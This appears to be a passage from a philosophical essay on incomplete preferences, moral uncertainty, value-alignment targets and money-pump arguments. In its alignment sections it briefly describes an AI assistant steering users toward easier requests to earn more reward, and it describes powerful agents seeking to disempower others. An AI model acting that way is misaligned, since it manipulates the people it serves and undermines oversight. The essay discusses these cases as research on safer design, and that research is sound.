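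The drawback is that choices made one at a time can form a cycle. In another of MacAskill's examples, populations A and C contain the same people, who are much better off on average in C but more equal in A. Population B contains different people. Someone has 99% credence in a view that ranks C far above A but cannot rank B against either, because it compares only populations made up of the same people. They have 1% credence in an egalitarian view that ranks A above B and B above C. This person should choose A over B and B over C, since only the egalitarian view ranks those pairs, but they should choose C over A. MacAskill accepts such cycles across separate choices. For pairs like A and B, his method agrees with the principle he rejected in Ross, but it can also weigh theories that conflict, as these do over A and C.

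The method also lets a small credence decide the choice wherever the favoured theory is silent. Suppose the person in Raz's example, who was offered money to leave their spouse for a month, is 99% sure that companionship and money are incomparable, and has 1% credence in a view on which only money counts. The first view permits either choice, so by this method they should take the money. Treating silence as "either will do" seems right for nihilism, which contains no reasons at all, but less so for a theory on which there are strong reasons on both sides.

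*Moral Uncertainty* offers a different repair. MacAskill and colleagues argue that if a theory contains rampant incomparability, there is no reason to treat its completions as sharing a scale with utilitarianism. They rescale each theory so that its scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread across the options. Dividing the utilitarian scores by a million gives 1 for the lives, 0.000001 for the headache and 0 for doing nothing. The completion most hostile to utilitarianism gives the headache 1, the lives slightly more than 0, and doing nothing 0. Both sets have a variance of about 2/9, and both put the lives and the headache about 1 apart, in opposite directions. Because utilitarianism has 99.99% of the credence, the lives win on every completion. On this method, the radical view could block the verdict only with a credence of about 50% or more.

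Tarsney objected to MacAskill and colleagues by comparing a utilitarian theory that values only pleasure with one that values both pleasure and beauty but treats them as absolutely incomparable. The theories seem to agree about pleasure, so it looks wrong to treat them as having no common scale. MacAskill and colleagues are not wholly convinced by the objection, and suggest that one could instead equalise the variance of pleasure and beauty within the second theory. That would restore the agreement about pleasure, but it would also set an exchange rate between two values that are incomparable under that theory. They do not claim to have resolved the problem completely.

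### Favourite theories, votes and bargains

The simplest method that avoids averaging across theories is My Favourite Theory, which follows whichever theory one thinks most likely. It needs no common scale, and a silent theory with 1% credence has no effect. But if the silent theory is the favourite, even at 51%, the method permits every option that theory leaves unranked, even if every other theory ranks one of those options above another. Tarsney considers a version that first groups theories that share a scale, then follows the group with the highest total credence. Suppose someone has 45% credence in a silent theory and 11% in each of five theories that share a scale. The original method follows the silent theory, but the grouped version follows the other five, which have a total credence of 55%.

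For theories that rank options without measuring the gaps between them, MacAskill recommends the Borda rule, a form of voting in which an option earns points from each theory according to its rank, weighted by credence. He applies it to Sophie, who has 99% credence in Kant's ethics and 1% in nihilism, and who could tell a grave lie for a small benefit. With two options, first place is worth one point more than second, so honesty gains a lead of 0.99 from Kant's ethics, and no completion of nihilism can reduce that lead by more than 0.01. MacAskill rejects the rule as a general solution because utilitarianism does measure gaps. When a billion lives are at stake, he sees no good reason to allow only completions of nihilism that only rank options, and a completion that assigns large enough numbers overturns the verdict.

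*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects to such point scores because they give an ordinal theory precise quantities that it does not contain. In one example, the options are to donate $5,000 to a malaria charity, donate $4,999, or bomb a school. Scoring these 3, 2 and 1 makes the gap between the two donations equal to the gap between donating $4,999 and bombing the school. The paper suggests that a theory that cannot tell those gaps apart in size may not deserve any credence, and proposes that many apparently ordinal theories actually have imprecise quantities. It compares these quantities to Chile's latitude, which is accurately given as a range.

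Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer to imagine that each theory has a representative who bargains over what to do. They start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should split their donation in proportion to their credences. But a simple split can be wasteful. In one of their cases, Jane is equally torn between two views. On the first, she should fund fertility treatment, because more happy people make the world better. On the second, she should fund contraception, because creating people harms them. If she gave half her money to each, the effects would cancel out. On both views, malaria nets are better than achieving nothing, so representatives who could make a deal would fund the nets.

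Bargaining theory usually assumes that each party can rank the possible deals, but a silent theory's representative cannot. If the representative accepts any deal, the silent theory has no influence, as in MacAskill's two-step method. If the representative accepts only deals that the theory ranks as improvements, even a tiny credence in the theory might block almost every deal. The idea of a bargain does not itself favour either rule for the representative.

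The table compares the other methods when one theory ranks x above y and the rest of the credence is in a theory where the gap between x and y has no limit.

| Method | 1% in the silent theory | 60% in the silent theory |
|---|---|---|
| All completions, on one scale | no verdict | no verdict |
| MacAskill's two steps | x | x |
| All completions, with equal variance | x | no verdict |
| All completions, with Borda points | x | no verdict |
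| My Favourite Theory | x | either |

When someone has 60% credence in a view that is silent, whether the other 40% should decide depends on why the view is silent. Someone who is 60% sure of nihilism should probably still choose x, but someone who is 60% sure that companionship and money are incomparable has more reason not to let the other 40% decide.

### When credences are imprecise

There can also be no verdict when every theory ranks every option. Suppose one theory puts x ahead of y by 10 and another puts y ahead by 200. If a person's credence in the second theory is p, x's expected lead is 10(1 − p) − 200p = 10 − 210p, which reaches zero when p is about 4.8%. If their credence is somewhere between 1% and 4%, x has the higher expected value across the whole range. If their evidence supports nothing narrower than 1% to 10%, x's lead could be anything from 7.9 to −11, and there is no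 verdict. MacAskill and colleagues write that everything in their book could be restated with imprecise credences. Their arguments may still hold after that change, but some cases that had a verdict would no longer have one.

Decision theorists represent imprecise credences by a set of probability functions and have proposed several rules for choosing with such a set. Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set. E-admissibility permits an option only if no alternative has a higher expected value on at least one particular function in the set. The two rules can differ when there are three or more options. Suppose the probability of some event is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Bet x pays 10 if the event happens, bet y pays 10 if it does not, and z pays 4.5 either way. z has a higher expected value than x when the probability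 is below 0.45, and a higher expected value than y when it is above 0.55. Neither bet is better than z across the whole range, so maximality permits z. But at every probability, x or y has an expected value of at least 5, so E-admissibility forbids z.

These rules have become important in a debate about cluelessness, the worry that we cannot tell whether our actions do more good than harm in the long run. Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, such as helping someone across a road, the act might accidentally lead to the birth of a tyrant or a great benefactor. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so Greaves thinks it reasonable to let the two possibilities cancel out. In complex cases, there are specific arguments on both sides, and nobody knows how to weigh them. For example, malaria nets save children's lives, and they may also change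 population growth and a country's economy for generations, for better or worse.

The orthodox response is to insist on exact credences even here. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions*, a forum post, quotes Greaves's description of this view, on which each person "will simply settle, by whatever means," on a credence function and maximise expected value. This always produces a verdict or an exact tie, but two people with the same evidence may reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Andreas Mogensen (2021) instead combined imprecise credences with maximality, and argued that people who care about the long-run good may then not be required to give to a charity that distributes malaria nets rather than one that grants wishes to seriously ill children.

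Anthony DiGiovanni extends the argument to every choice made for the sake of the impartial good, meaning the good of everyone affected, anywhere and at any time. People have not thought of some of the outcomes that matter and can describe others only coarsely, as in "AI takes over". In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni compares strategies under every plausible way of making these outcomes precise. If one strategy is better under some and worse under others, nothing justifies ranking them. DiGiovanni argues that this is true of any two strategies, so concern for the impartial good gives no reason to choose one over the other. Other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, still apply.

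One reply is that the effects nobody has thought of should cancel out, as in Greaves's simple cases. DiGiovanni answers that each newly discovered consideration changes what people should expect of those still undiscovered, so there is no reason to assume an exact balance. Another reply is that we have to choose something. We do, but that does not show that the option we choose is better. The dispute was still active in June 2026, when *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited essays on DiGiovanni's series and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique.

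Many critics think the conclusion permits too much. They would sooner reject one of the argument's premises than accept that the impartial good never favours preventing a disaster over doing nothing. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly perceive which action is impartially better, because that depends on more consequences than intuition can survey. DiGiovanni adds that intuitions deserve more trust where people understand the mechanisms at work or have succeeded repeatedly in similar cases, so ordinary decisions can still have verdicts. Whether a decision has a verdict therefore depends heavily on the width of the credence range, and there is no agreed method for setting it. In the example of the two theories, raising the upper end of the range from 4% to 10% was enough to remove the verdict.

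*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* responds to a similar objection about theories rather than credences. If a theory only orders the options, its completions have no upper or lower limit, and rules for imprecise choiceworthiness then forbid little beyond options that are worse on some theory and better on none. The paper argues that if this seems too permissive, either the rule is wrong or the theory has more structure than people supposed, and it suggests that theories often do have more structure. For example, on any credible theory, bombing a school is much worse than donating one dollar less. Someone who finds cluelessness absurd could similarly argue that the range of credences was too wide. But intuitions about the school are much firmer than intuitions about the long-run effects of malaria nets, and without independent evidence for a narrower range, the critic would be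 choosing the credences to fit the verdict.

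## Should the values an AI is aligned to contain gaps?

Developers have to decide what an AI should aim at before philosophers settle whether Sartre's student faced incomparable options. In an early proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that the first very powerful AI should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, had spent longer growing up together and were closer to the people they wish they were. The AI would act only where people would agree, and leave the rest open.

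### Acting only where idealised wishes agree

Yudkowsky's simplest case is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his "volition" is for B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. On harder questions, the AI has to model a Fred who has learned and reflected far more, and Yudkowsky names three quantities that limit how much the result can be trusted:

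- Spread is unpredictability. Perhaps the most the AI can say is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

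Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence is not the same as a majority vote. Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

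When people's wishes conflict, the AI does not choose between them. If humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI "does not guess" but leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. The target therefore gives no verdict in some cases and specifies what the AI does instead.

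Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days and recorded the change in the essay. The AI's first task was to find out what humanity would like to replace it with, but strict rules about agreement could leave people stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moved the rules about coherence out of the core proposal and made them features that humanity might choose to keep or drop. The same worry applies to gaps in general, because disagreement favours whatever is already in place when change requires agreement. For example, Yudkowsky would like to change the fact that people age, but if an AI held back because people disagreed about ending ageing, everyone would continue to age.

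It is also unclear whether extrapolation makes the gaps smaller. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But he notes that uncertainty about what kind of person to become may affect millions of other decisions. A commenter on the forum post *CEV* expected idealised wishes to diverge more the further anyone extrapolated them, and proposed finding the coherent wishes before extrapolating.

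### Which idealised self?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that there is a single idealised self to consult. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after some process of idealisation, such as gaining full information. But what they would value may depend on the process. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. Should an altruist's idealisation include reading it? The altruist may regard the book as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. Even if every process ends with the same information, the order in which a person learns it might change what they end up valuing.

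The process has to be chosen somehow, and Carlsmith finds problems with each option. Facts about the world do not single out one process. The person's present attitudes might, but people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as about what to value. Appealing to the person's idealised attitudes is circular, and the test is too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

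Carlsmith thinks some answers are still ruled out, because although a person's possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, hardly any of them would want to spend a life torturing cats or eating bricks. As with the permissible weights on liberty and welfare, each defensible process of idealisation supplies one ranking, and the target contains only the verdicts they share. Carlsmith thinks the person has to settle the rest by choosing, and no hypothetical self can do it for them. If he is right, an AI that ran one process and acted on the result would be making a choice that belongs to the person.

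### Four conditions that clash

A single person can also hold principles that no ranking satisfies. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from results that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved about populations. The simplest has four conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal:

- **Quality.** There is a perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
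- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare. For some larger group at the lowest level, giving everyone in both groups the middle level would be at least as good.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.

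Suppose that 1,000 people at welfare 100 are the kind of population Quality describes, and that a second group of 99,000 people is large enough for Inequality Aversion.

| Population | Members | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1,000 at 100 | at least as good as Z | Quality |
| X | 1,000 at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | at least as good as W | Dominance Addition |
| Y | 100,000 at 2 | at least as good as X | Inequality Aversion |
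| Z | 100,000 at 3 | better than Y | Egalitarian Dominance |

Z is better than Y, Y is at least as good as X, and X is at least as good as W, so Z is better than W. But Quality requires W to be at least as good as Z. Any utility function over populations must therefore break at least one of the four conditions.

Eckersley argues that learning the utility function from people would not help. Supervisors who share these intuitions will produce the same cycle when they compare populations two at a time, and a network that outputs a complete ranking has to contradict at least one of their judgments. The problem also arises in practice, because software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests has to trade off the length of people's lives, their quality of life and their fertility. Some philosophers would give up one of the conditions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to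 build that choice into a high-stakes system while there is so little agreement about which condition to give up.

### Two ways to loosen the circle

Eckersley's first alternative is a partial ordering. It cannot satisfy all four conditions either, but it can leave a pair unranked instead of ranking it in the wrong order. For example, the target could contain two utility functions, total welfare and average welfare, and rank populations only when the two agree.

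| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| W | 100,000 | 100 |
| X | 200,000 | 2 |
| Y | 200,000 | 2 |
| Z | 300,000 | 3 |

Both functions rank Z above Y and score X and Y as equal, so Egalitarian Dominance and Inequality Aversion hold. They rank W and X differently, and also W and Z, so the target returns no verdict on the pairs that Dominance Addition and Quality cover. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction".

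He proves that at least two conditions must become uncertain in this way. If W and Z were the only unranked pair, the other three conditions would still rank Z above Y, Y at least as high as X, and X at least as high as W. Together these rank Z above W, so the pair would be ranked after all, in the order that Quality forbids.

The choice is therefore between breaking one condition outright and leaving two unsettled. Someone who cares only about total welfare breaks Quality alone, accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, and may fairly ask why two unsettled conditions are better than one broken one. Leaving Dominance Addition unsettled may be a smaller loss than it looks, because as worded it requires only that X is not worse than W, which is true if the two are unranked. Still, the theorem shows only that at least one of the four intuitions is too strong. We would also expect that if a correct complete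 ranking existed and nobody had identified it, so the theorem does not show that values have gaps.

Eckersley's second alternative suits that possibility better. It keeps complete rankings but spreads probability over them. Since every complete ranking breaks at least one condition, the probabilities of breaking the four conditions must add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 25% or more. For a circle of n conditions, at least one probability is 1/n or more. Someone with 60% credence in total welfare and 40% in average welfare has a 60% chance of breaking Quality and a 40% chance of breaking Dominance Addition.

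Probabilities give a system more to act on than no verdict does. The system could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads the runner-up by more than a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Eckersley concedes that the biggest difficulty with partial orderings is knowing how to act on them, and that none of the available fallbacks is ideal.

He also conjectures that gaps would make powerful systems safer. On his account, powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove either claim. A gap restrains a system only where the functions in its target disagree. If controlling more resources would raise both total and average welfare, a system that follows both functions will rank taking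 that control first.

### Gaps that people have and gaps that designers add

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest considering AI systems with incomplete preferences, partly because these could represent human preferences more faithfully. Someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom may leave the two unranked. An AI with a complete ranking would reliably promote one outcome over the other before people had formed a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such systems would push people towards particular careers or forms of society.

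Their second reason is safety. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for completing an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and tries to maximise its total. It gains 6 points whenever it talks a user into making the easy request instead of the hard one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant a complete ranking of outcomes within each fixed schedule of requests, but no ranking between outcomes from different schedules. The assistant would still try to do well at whatever the user asked, but would have no preference about what the user asks. They adapt the idea from Thornley's work on AI systems that do not resist being shut down. They admit that nobody knows how to engineer such preferences at scale, and they don't claim that safety requires them.

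These are arguments for different gaps. Designers would make the assistant undecided between schedules to stop it from interfering, not to copy anything in the user's values. The user may firmly prefer to get help with the hard problem. People can therefore accept or reject the safety argument whether or not they think human values have gaps.

### The case for a complete target

Stuart Armstrong accepts that people's preferences are incomplete and contradictory, but proposes to build a complete utility function from them anyway. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI does most of the inference about what people prefer and humans supply the right assumptions.

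The process starts with what Armstrong calls partial preferences, in which a person compares situations along one dimension and holds everything else fixed. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. The AI would find more of them by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual frame of mind. It would then group similar preferences and extend each group to every possible situation, so that the fear of mugging becomes a general aversion to violence and theft. Finally, it would put the results on a common scale, weight them and add them up. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would adjust the weights.

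Armstrong chooses a utility function because he thinks utility functions are more likely than other kinds of preferences to stay the same when an agent modifies itself, and are easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another. He also expects human preferences to become fixed fairly soon. If so, it would be better to construct a stable set of values deliberately than to start with an unstable one and let it drift until it settles. Yudkowsky's plan to wait for people to decide looks better if they will have a long time to do so.

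Gaps also cause a practical problem, because an optimiser improves a plan by comparing it with alternatives and makes no progress when most comparisons return no verdict. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. Suppose these four values vary independently and the alignment target permits no trade-offs between them. If we pick two policies at random, the chance that one is better on all four is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. With ten values it is about one in 500. Limiting how the values can be weighted would settle more comparisons, but setting those limits requires judging how much each value matters.

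A utility function is also a compact summary that covers cases nobody has considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant this, and point out that a bare list of comparisons, with gaps wherever nobody has compared two options, would be enormous and offer little guidance in new situations. Their preferred alternatives keep some of the compactness, for example by storing a separate score for each value, or an interval instead of a single number. Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be led into losses is a separate dispute, over what decision theorists call coherence arguments.

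Spizzirri believes many human values are incommensurable, but gives one of the better arguments against relying on gaps. A system can keep a list of options that no other option beats on every value, but it must choose one when it acts. It can apply an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human each time, which does not scale. On this view, a partial ordering only postpones the weighting. Spizzirri proposes a target that always remains open to revision, rather than a complete one, but leaves unresolved whether anyone can build it.

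### Does acting amount to judging?

An agent can choose one option over another without judging it better. Even a complete target can contain exact ties, in which case the agent picks between equally good options. Defenders of complete targets therefore cannot go further and claim that an agent always ranks two options by taking one over the other, whatever it reports.

A system that ranks two policies and a system that returns no verdict differ in what they will give up and in how they choose over many cases. With a weight of 0.45 on liberty, policy A beats policy B by 0.15. A system with that target would accept any loss below 0.15 to replace B with A, and in a million identical cases it would choose A every time. A system that returns no verdict and flips a coin would choose A about half the time, and its values would not require it to accept any loss to make the switch. But if it replaced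 the coin with a fixed rule that always favoured liberty, its choices would look just like those of a system that ranks liberty first, so whether acting amounts to judging depends on how the system breaks the deadlock.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions that separates ranking the options from choosing one. People first evaluate the options by separate standards, then weigh those standards against each other as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they choose using whatever ranking they have. The researchers offer this as a description of people, not a design for AI, but an AI system built the same way could record which of its choices followed from its values and which came from a tie-break between unranked options.

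That record matters for Spizzirri's complaint about hidden weightings. Some developers train models on written principles that conflict, such as "be helpful" and "be harmless", without specifying how to resolve the conflict. Training then produces an implicit weighting that even the designers cannot read, and Spizzirri thinks this is worse than a weighting stated openly. Critics can at least dispute an explicit number. But a developer can also write down a tie-break and label it as one. The developer could then change the rule without claiming that anyone's values had changed, and the system could truthfully tell users that the values had not settled the matter.

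The label becomes less useful as the gaps get wider. If a target ranks only one pair in 500, the tie-break makes nearly all the decisions, and describing the system as acting on the values would be misleading. Someone who designs a target with gaps therefore has to limit the permissible weights enough that the values determine a meaningful share of the decisions, and has to defend those limits much as the designer of a complete target defends a single weight.

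### Does filling a gap misreport the values?

Armstrong can answer the charge of misreporting by saying that there is nothing to misreport. He thinks the utility function has to be constructed, and that no version is uniquely correct. Many choices in the construction are arbitrary, but he hopes they will not matter much, because any reasonable version would include strong preferences against disasters. That is plausible for disasters, and Carlsmith also expects a person's idealised selves to agree about them. It is less reassuring for decisions like the emigrant's, where two reasonable versions could lead to opposite recommendations about how to live.

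Yudkowsky's notion of distance helps separate the cases. Some gaps exist only because a person has never considered the question. If they would readily accept the answer once someone explained it, filling the gap extends their values in a way they can recognise. The emigrant, however, has already considered the question and remains torn. A system that reports a preference for security adds a preference the emigrant doesn't have, even if the number it used lies in the middle of a reasonable range. In other cases, nobody knows how a preference extends. Someone may value conscious happiness but have no idea whether an unfamiliar physical system has a mind, and assigning that system a number would hide an unsolved philosophical problem.

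A person's preferences about how to resolve conflicts between their preferences could settle some of the remaining cases. Spizzirri replies that these higher-level preferences are also values and can conflict in the same way, so the process either goes on forever or stops at an arbitrary point. This objection applies to anyone who is torn at both levels, but not to a person whose higher-level preferences happen to agree.

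Some people may also want a conflict to stay open until they have resolved it themselves. Armstrong allows preferences about how the AI builds the utility function, but not about the form of the result. For example, a person can want simple preferences to get more weight, but the AI would disregard a wish for the finished function to be simple. It seems that it would also have to disregard a wish for the result to contain gaps. The synthesis could still count the person's desire to decide for themselves, but would have to weigh it against everything else they want.

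## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be led into a loss?

If an AI leaves two options unranked, someone might be able to exploit it through a series of trades. No single trade would go against its preferences, but it would end up with something worse than it started with. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump, and some conclude that a rational agent must rank every pair of options.

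### The basic pump

The policies from earlier sections provide an example of how incomplete preferences can lead to a loss. When the permissible weights on liberty run from 0.3 to 0.6, policy A+ is better than policy A, and policy B is unranked against both. Suppose an agent has A+ and someone offers to swap it for B. The agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, so its preferences permit the swap. The same person then offers A for B, and its preferences permit that too. The agent now has A, although it could have kept A+. It might even pay a little to get A+ back, and then the trades could start again.

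An agent that considered A+ and B exactly equal would avoid this loss, because it would prefer B to A and so refuse the second swap. The pump works because two options the agent doesn't rank can remain unranked when one becomes slightly better or worse, whereas the same change would break a tie.

However, the agent's preferences permit the swaps but don't require them. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson concedes that the basic pump is therefore a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may refuse the second swap and keep B. He also thinks that a rational agent who foresaw both offers would refuse the first, because accepting it could leave the agent with A, which is worse than A+, but not with anything better than A+. He also presents a stronger pump that exploits this caution.

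### A pump that forces the loss

Suppose an agent has an apple and cannot rank it against an orange, even if one of them comes with a loss of a cent or two. It knows it will get up to four offers. Accepting one ends the sequence.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple, minus 1 cent | offer 2 |
| 2 | apple, minus 2 cents | offer 3 |
| 3 | orange | offer 4 |
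| 4 | orange, minus 1 cent | apple |

By refusing all four offers, the agent would keep the apple for free. But a cautious agent that works backwards from the last offer reasons as follows:

1. At offer 4, either choice is allowed, because the two outcomes are unranked.
2. At offer 3, refusing could therefore lead to an orange minus 1 cent, and could not lead to anything better than an orange. The agent would accept.
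3. At offer 2, refusing would therefore lead to an orange, which is unranked against an apple minus 2 cents. Either choice is allowed.
4. At offer 1, refusing could therefore lead to an apple minus 2 cents, and could not lead to anything better than an apple minus 1 cent. The agent accepts.

The agent has paid a cent for an apple it already had. Gustafsson chains many of these money pumps together to build a version in which the agent pays a large sum to avoid the rest of the chain.

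The argument has ten premises. One is that it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free. Another is that if a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational, unless the fault lies in the agent's beliefs or preferences. A third is that if a gap remains when one option is made worse, it also remains when the other is made worse. The most disputed premise in the debate about AI is decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available. Gustafsson defends it by comparing options already given up to sunk costs. Once the agent has swapped A+ for B, A+ is no longer available, so it should not affect whether the agent takes A.

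Gustafsson does not assume that anyone is likely to meet such a money pump, since he wants to show what rationality requires. He also thinks completeness is less demanding than it sounds. Just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, an agent can have complete preferences if it is disposed to rank any two options when it compares them.

### Remembering what one has turned down

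An agent can escape both pumps if it remembers its earlier choices. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In the basic pump, an agent that follows this rule will refuse A after giving up A+.

The rule also blocks the stronger money pump. At offer 4, the agent has already turned down an orange, so it will not accept an orange minus 1 cent. At offer 2, it has already turned down an apple minus 1 cent, so it will not accept an apple minus 2 cents. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to an apple or an orange. Neither is worse than an apple minus 1 cent, and the apple is better, so by Gustafsson's own standard of caution the agent should refuse to pay.

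This breaks decision-tree separability, because two agents with the same preferences and the same remaining options may choose differently if they refused different options earlier. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) accepts that some philosophers consider resolute choice (making a plan and sticking to it) irrational, but argues that an engineer only needs to know whether an AI system can choose resolutely, and it clearly can. *There are no coherence theorems* similarly separates the claim that rationality requires complete preferences from the claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have them. The money pump would support the second claim only if we had reason to expect such systems not to follow rules like Thornley's, and Gustafsson's argument gives no such reason.

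Some people who reject the money-pump argument do not accept that resolute agents are irrational. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

Thornley's rule needs some foresight, since an agent that turned down A+ might later find that A is all it can get. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) therefore applies a similar rule to whole plans. At each choice, the agent considers the plans its preferences still allow and excludes any that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never carries out a plan when it could have carried out one it prefers. The result holds for decision problems of any size, relative to what the agent knows, so incomplete preferences do not force an agent into a loss.

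### Does the agent end up with complete preferences anyway?

An agent that has turned down A+ and follows Thornley's rule will always choose B over A, as if it ranked B higher. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that Petersen's rule merely "frontloads" this process, closing the gaps in the agent's preferences as soon as it makes its plan. The agent's choices within a single history may fit a complete ranking, but that ranking depends on the history. If the agent had turned down an improved version of B instead of A+, it would have to choose A over B.

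John Wentworth has argued on both sides of this question. His post *Why Subagents?* models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences. *Why Not Subagents?*, his later post with David Lorell, explains that the committee makes a trade only if every member prefers it. Such an agent might refuse to trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, and also refuse the reverse trade. Nobody can lead it into a loss, because every trade it accepts is an improvement for all its members.

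*Why Not Subagents?* then argues, building on a point by Nate Soares, that the members would make contracts with each other that fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. For example, suppose one member gives liberty a weight of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.6. They expect to be offered one of two trades, with equal probability. One replaces policy A with policy B. The other replaces policy C, which scores 3 on liberty and 7 on welfare, with policy D, which scores 9 on liberty and 4 on welfare.

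| Trade | Change at weight 0.3 | Change at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| C for D | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Average | +0.3 | +0.6 |

Without a contract, one member or the other vetoes each trade. If they agree in advance to accept whichever trade is offered, both expect to gain. The agent then behaves like one that gives liberty a single weight between 1/3 and 3/7. It could also accept only the first trade, like an agent with a weight below 1/3, or only the second, like an agent with a weight above 3/7. Refusing both trades is the only one of the four policies that is worse than another at both members' weights, and the only one that no single weight would produce.

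This supports Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion about behaviour, at least for agents that can foresee their choices and keep their agreements. But the agent's values don't determine which of the three remaining policies it adopts. The example is compatible with Petersen's view that gaps don't make agents follow strategies that are worse by their own standards. An agent with gaps can also accept both trades without considering B better than A.

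When Wentworth's committee reaches a gap, it keeps whatever it has, while Thornley's agents choose at random, partly because some choices have no obvious status quo. But random choice doesn't avoid the pressure to make contracts. An agent that accepted each trade half the time would expect gains of only 0.15 and 0.3 at the two weights, less in each case than if it accepted both trades.

### A prize in an unknown box

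Uncertainty creates another way to incur a loss. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) introduced a puzzle called opaque sweetening. A fair coin toss determines which of two boxes contains an apple and which an orange. Someone then adds a cent to the left box, and the agent must choose a box without knowing how the coin landed.

| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | apple and 1 cent | orange |
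| Tails | orange and 1 cent | apple |

If the agent knew the coin had landed heads, it would have no preference between the boxes, because a cent doesn't settle the comparison between an apple and an orange. The same is true for tails. But when the agent doesn't know how the coin landed, each box offers an equal chance of an apple or an orange, and the left box also has a cent in it, which seems to be enough reason to choose the left box.

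In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) describe this as a conflict between two principles. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes, so it must take the left box. Statewise Maximality permits a gamble that is certain not to produce a worse outcome than the alternative, so the agent may take the right box. One argument for permitting the right box is that a fully informed agent would not prefer the left one. Francis and Gustafsson reject that argument and defend Stochastic Dominance.

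Repetition makes their conclusion more plausible. An agent that took the right box in 1,000 independent rounds would expect as many apples and oranges as one that always took the left, but would end up $10 poorer. Comparing options at every permissible weight avoids this loss if the comparison uses each option's average worth, because adding a prize to an option raises its average at every weight. However, Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from Hare's puzzle and shows that no decision theory for agents who are torn in this way can meet a handful of plausible constraints all at once.

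A designer who leaves some definite outcomes unranked against each other therefore still has to decide how the agent should treat gambles over those outcomes. Thornley's proposal for AI systems that allow people to shut them down depends mostly on that decision.

### No preference about when to shut down

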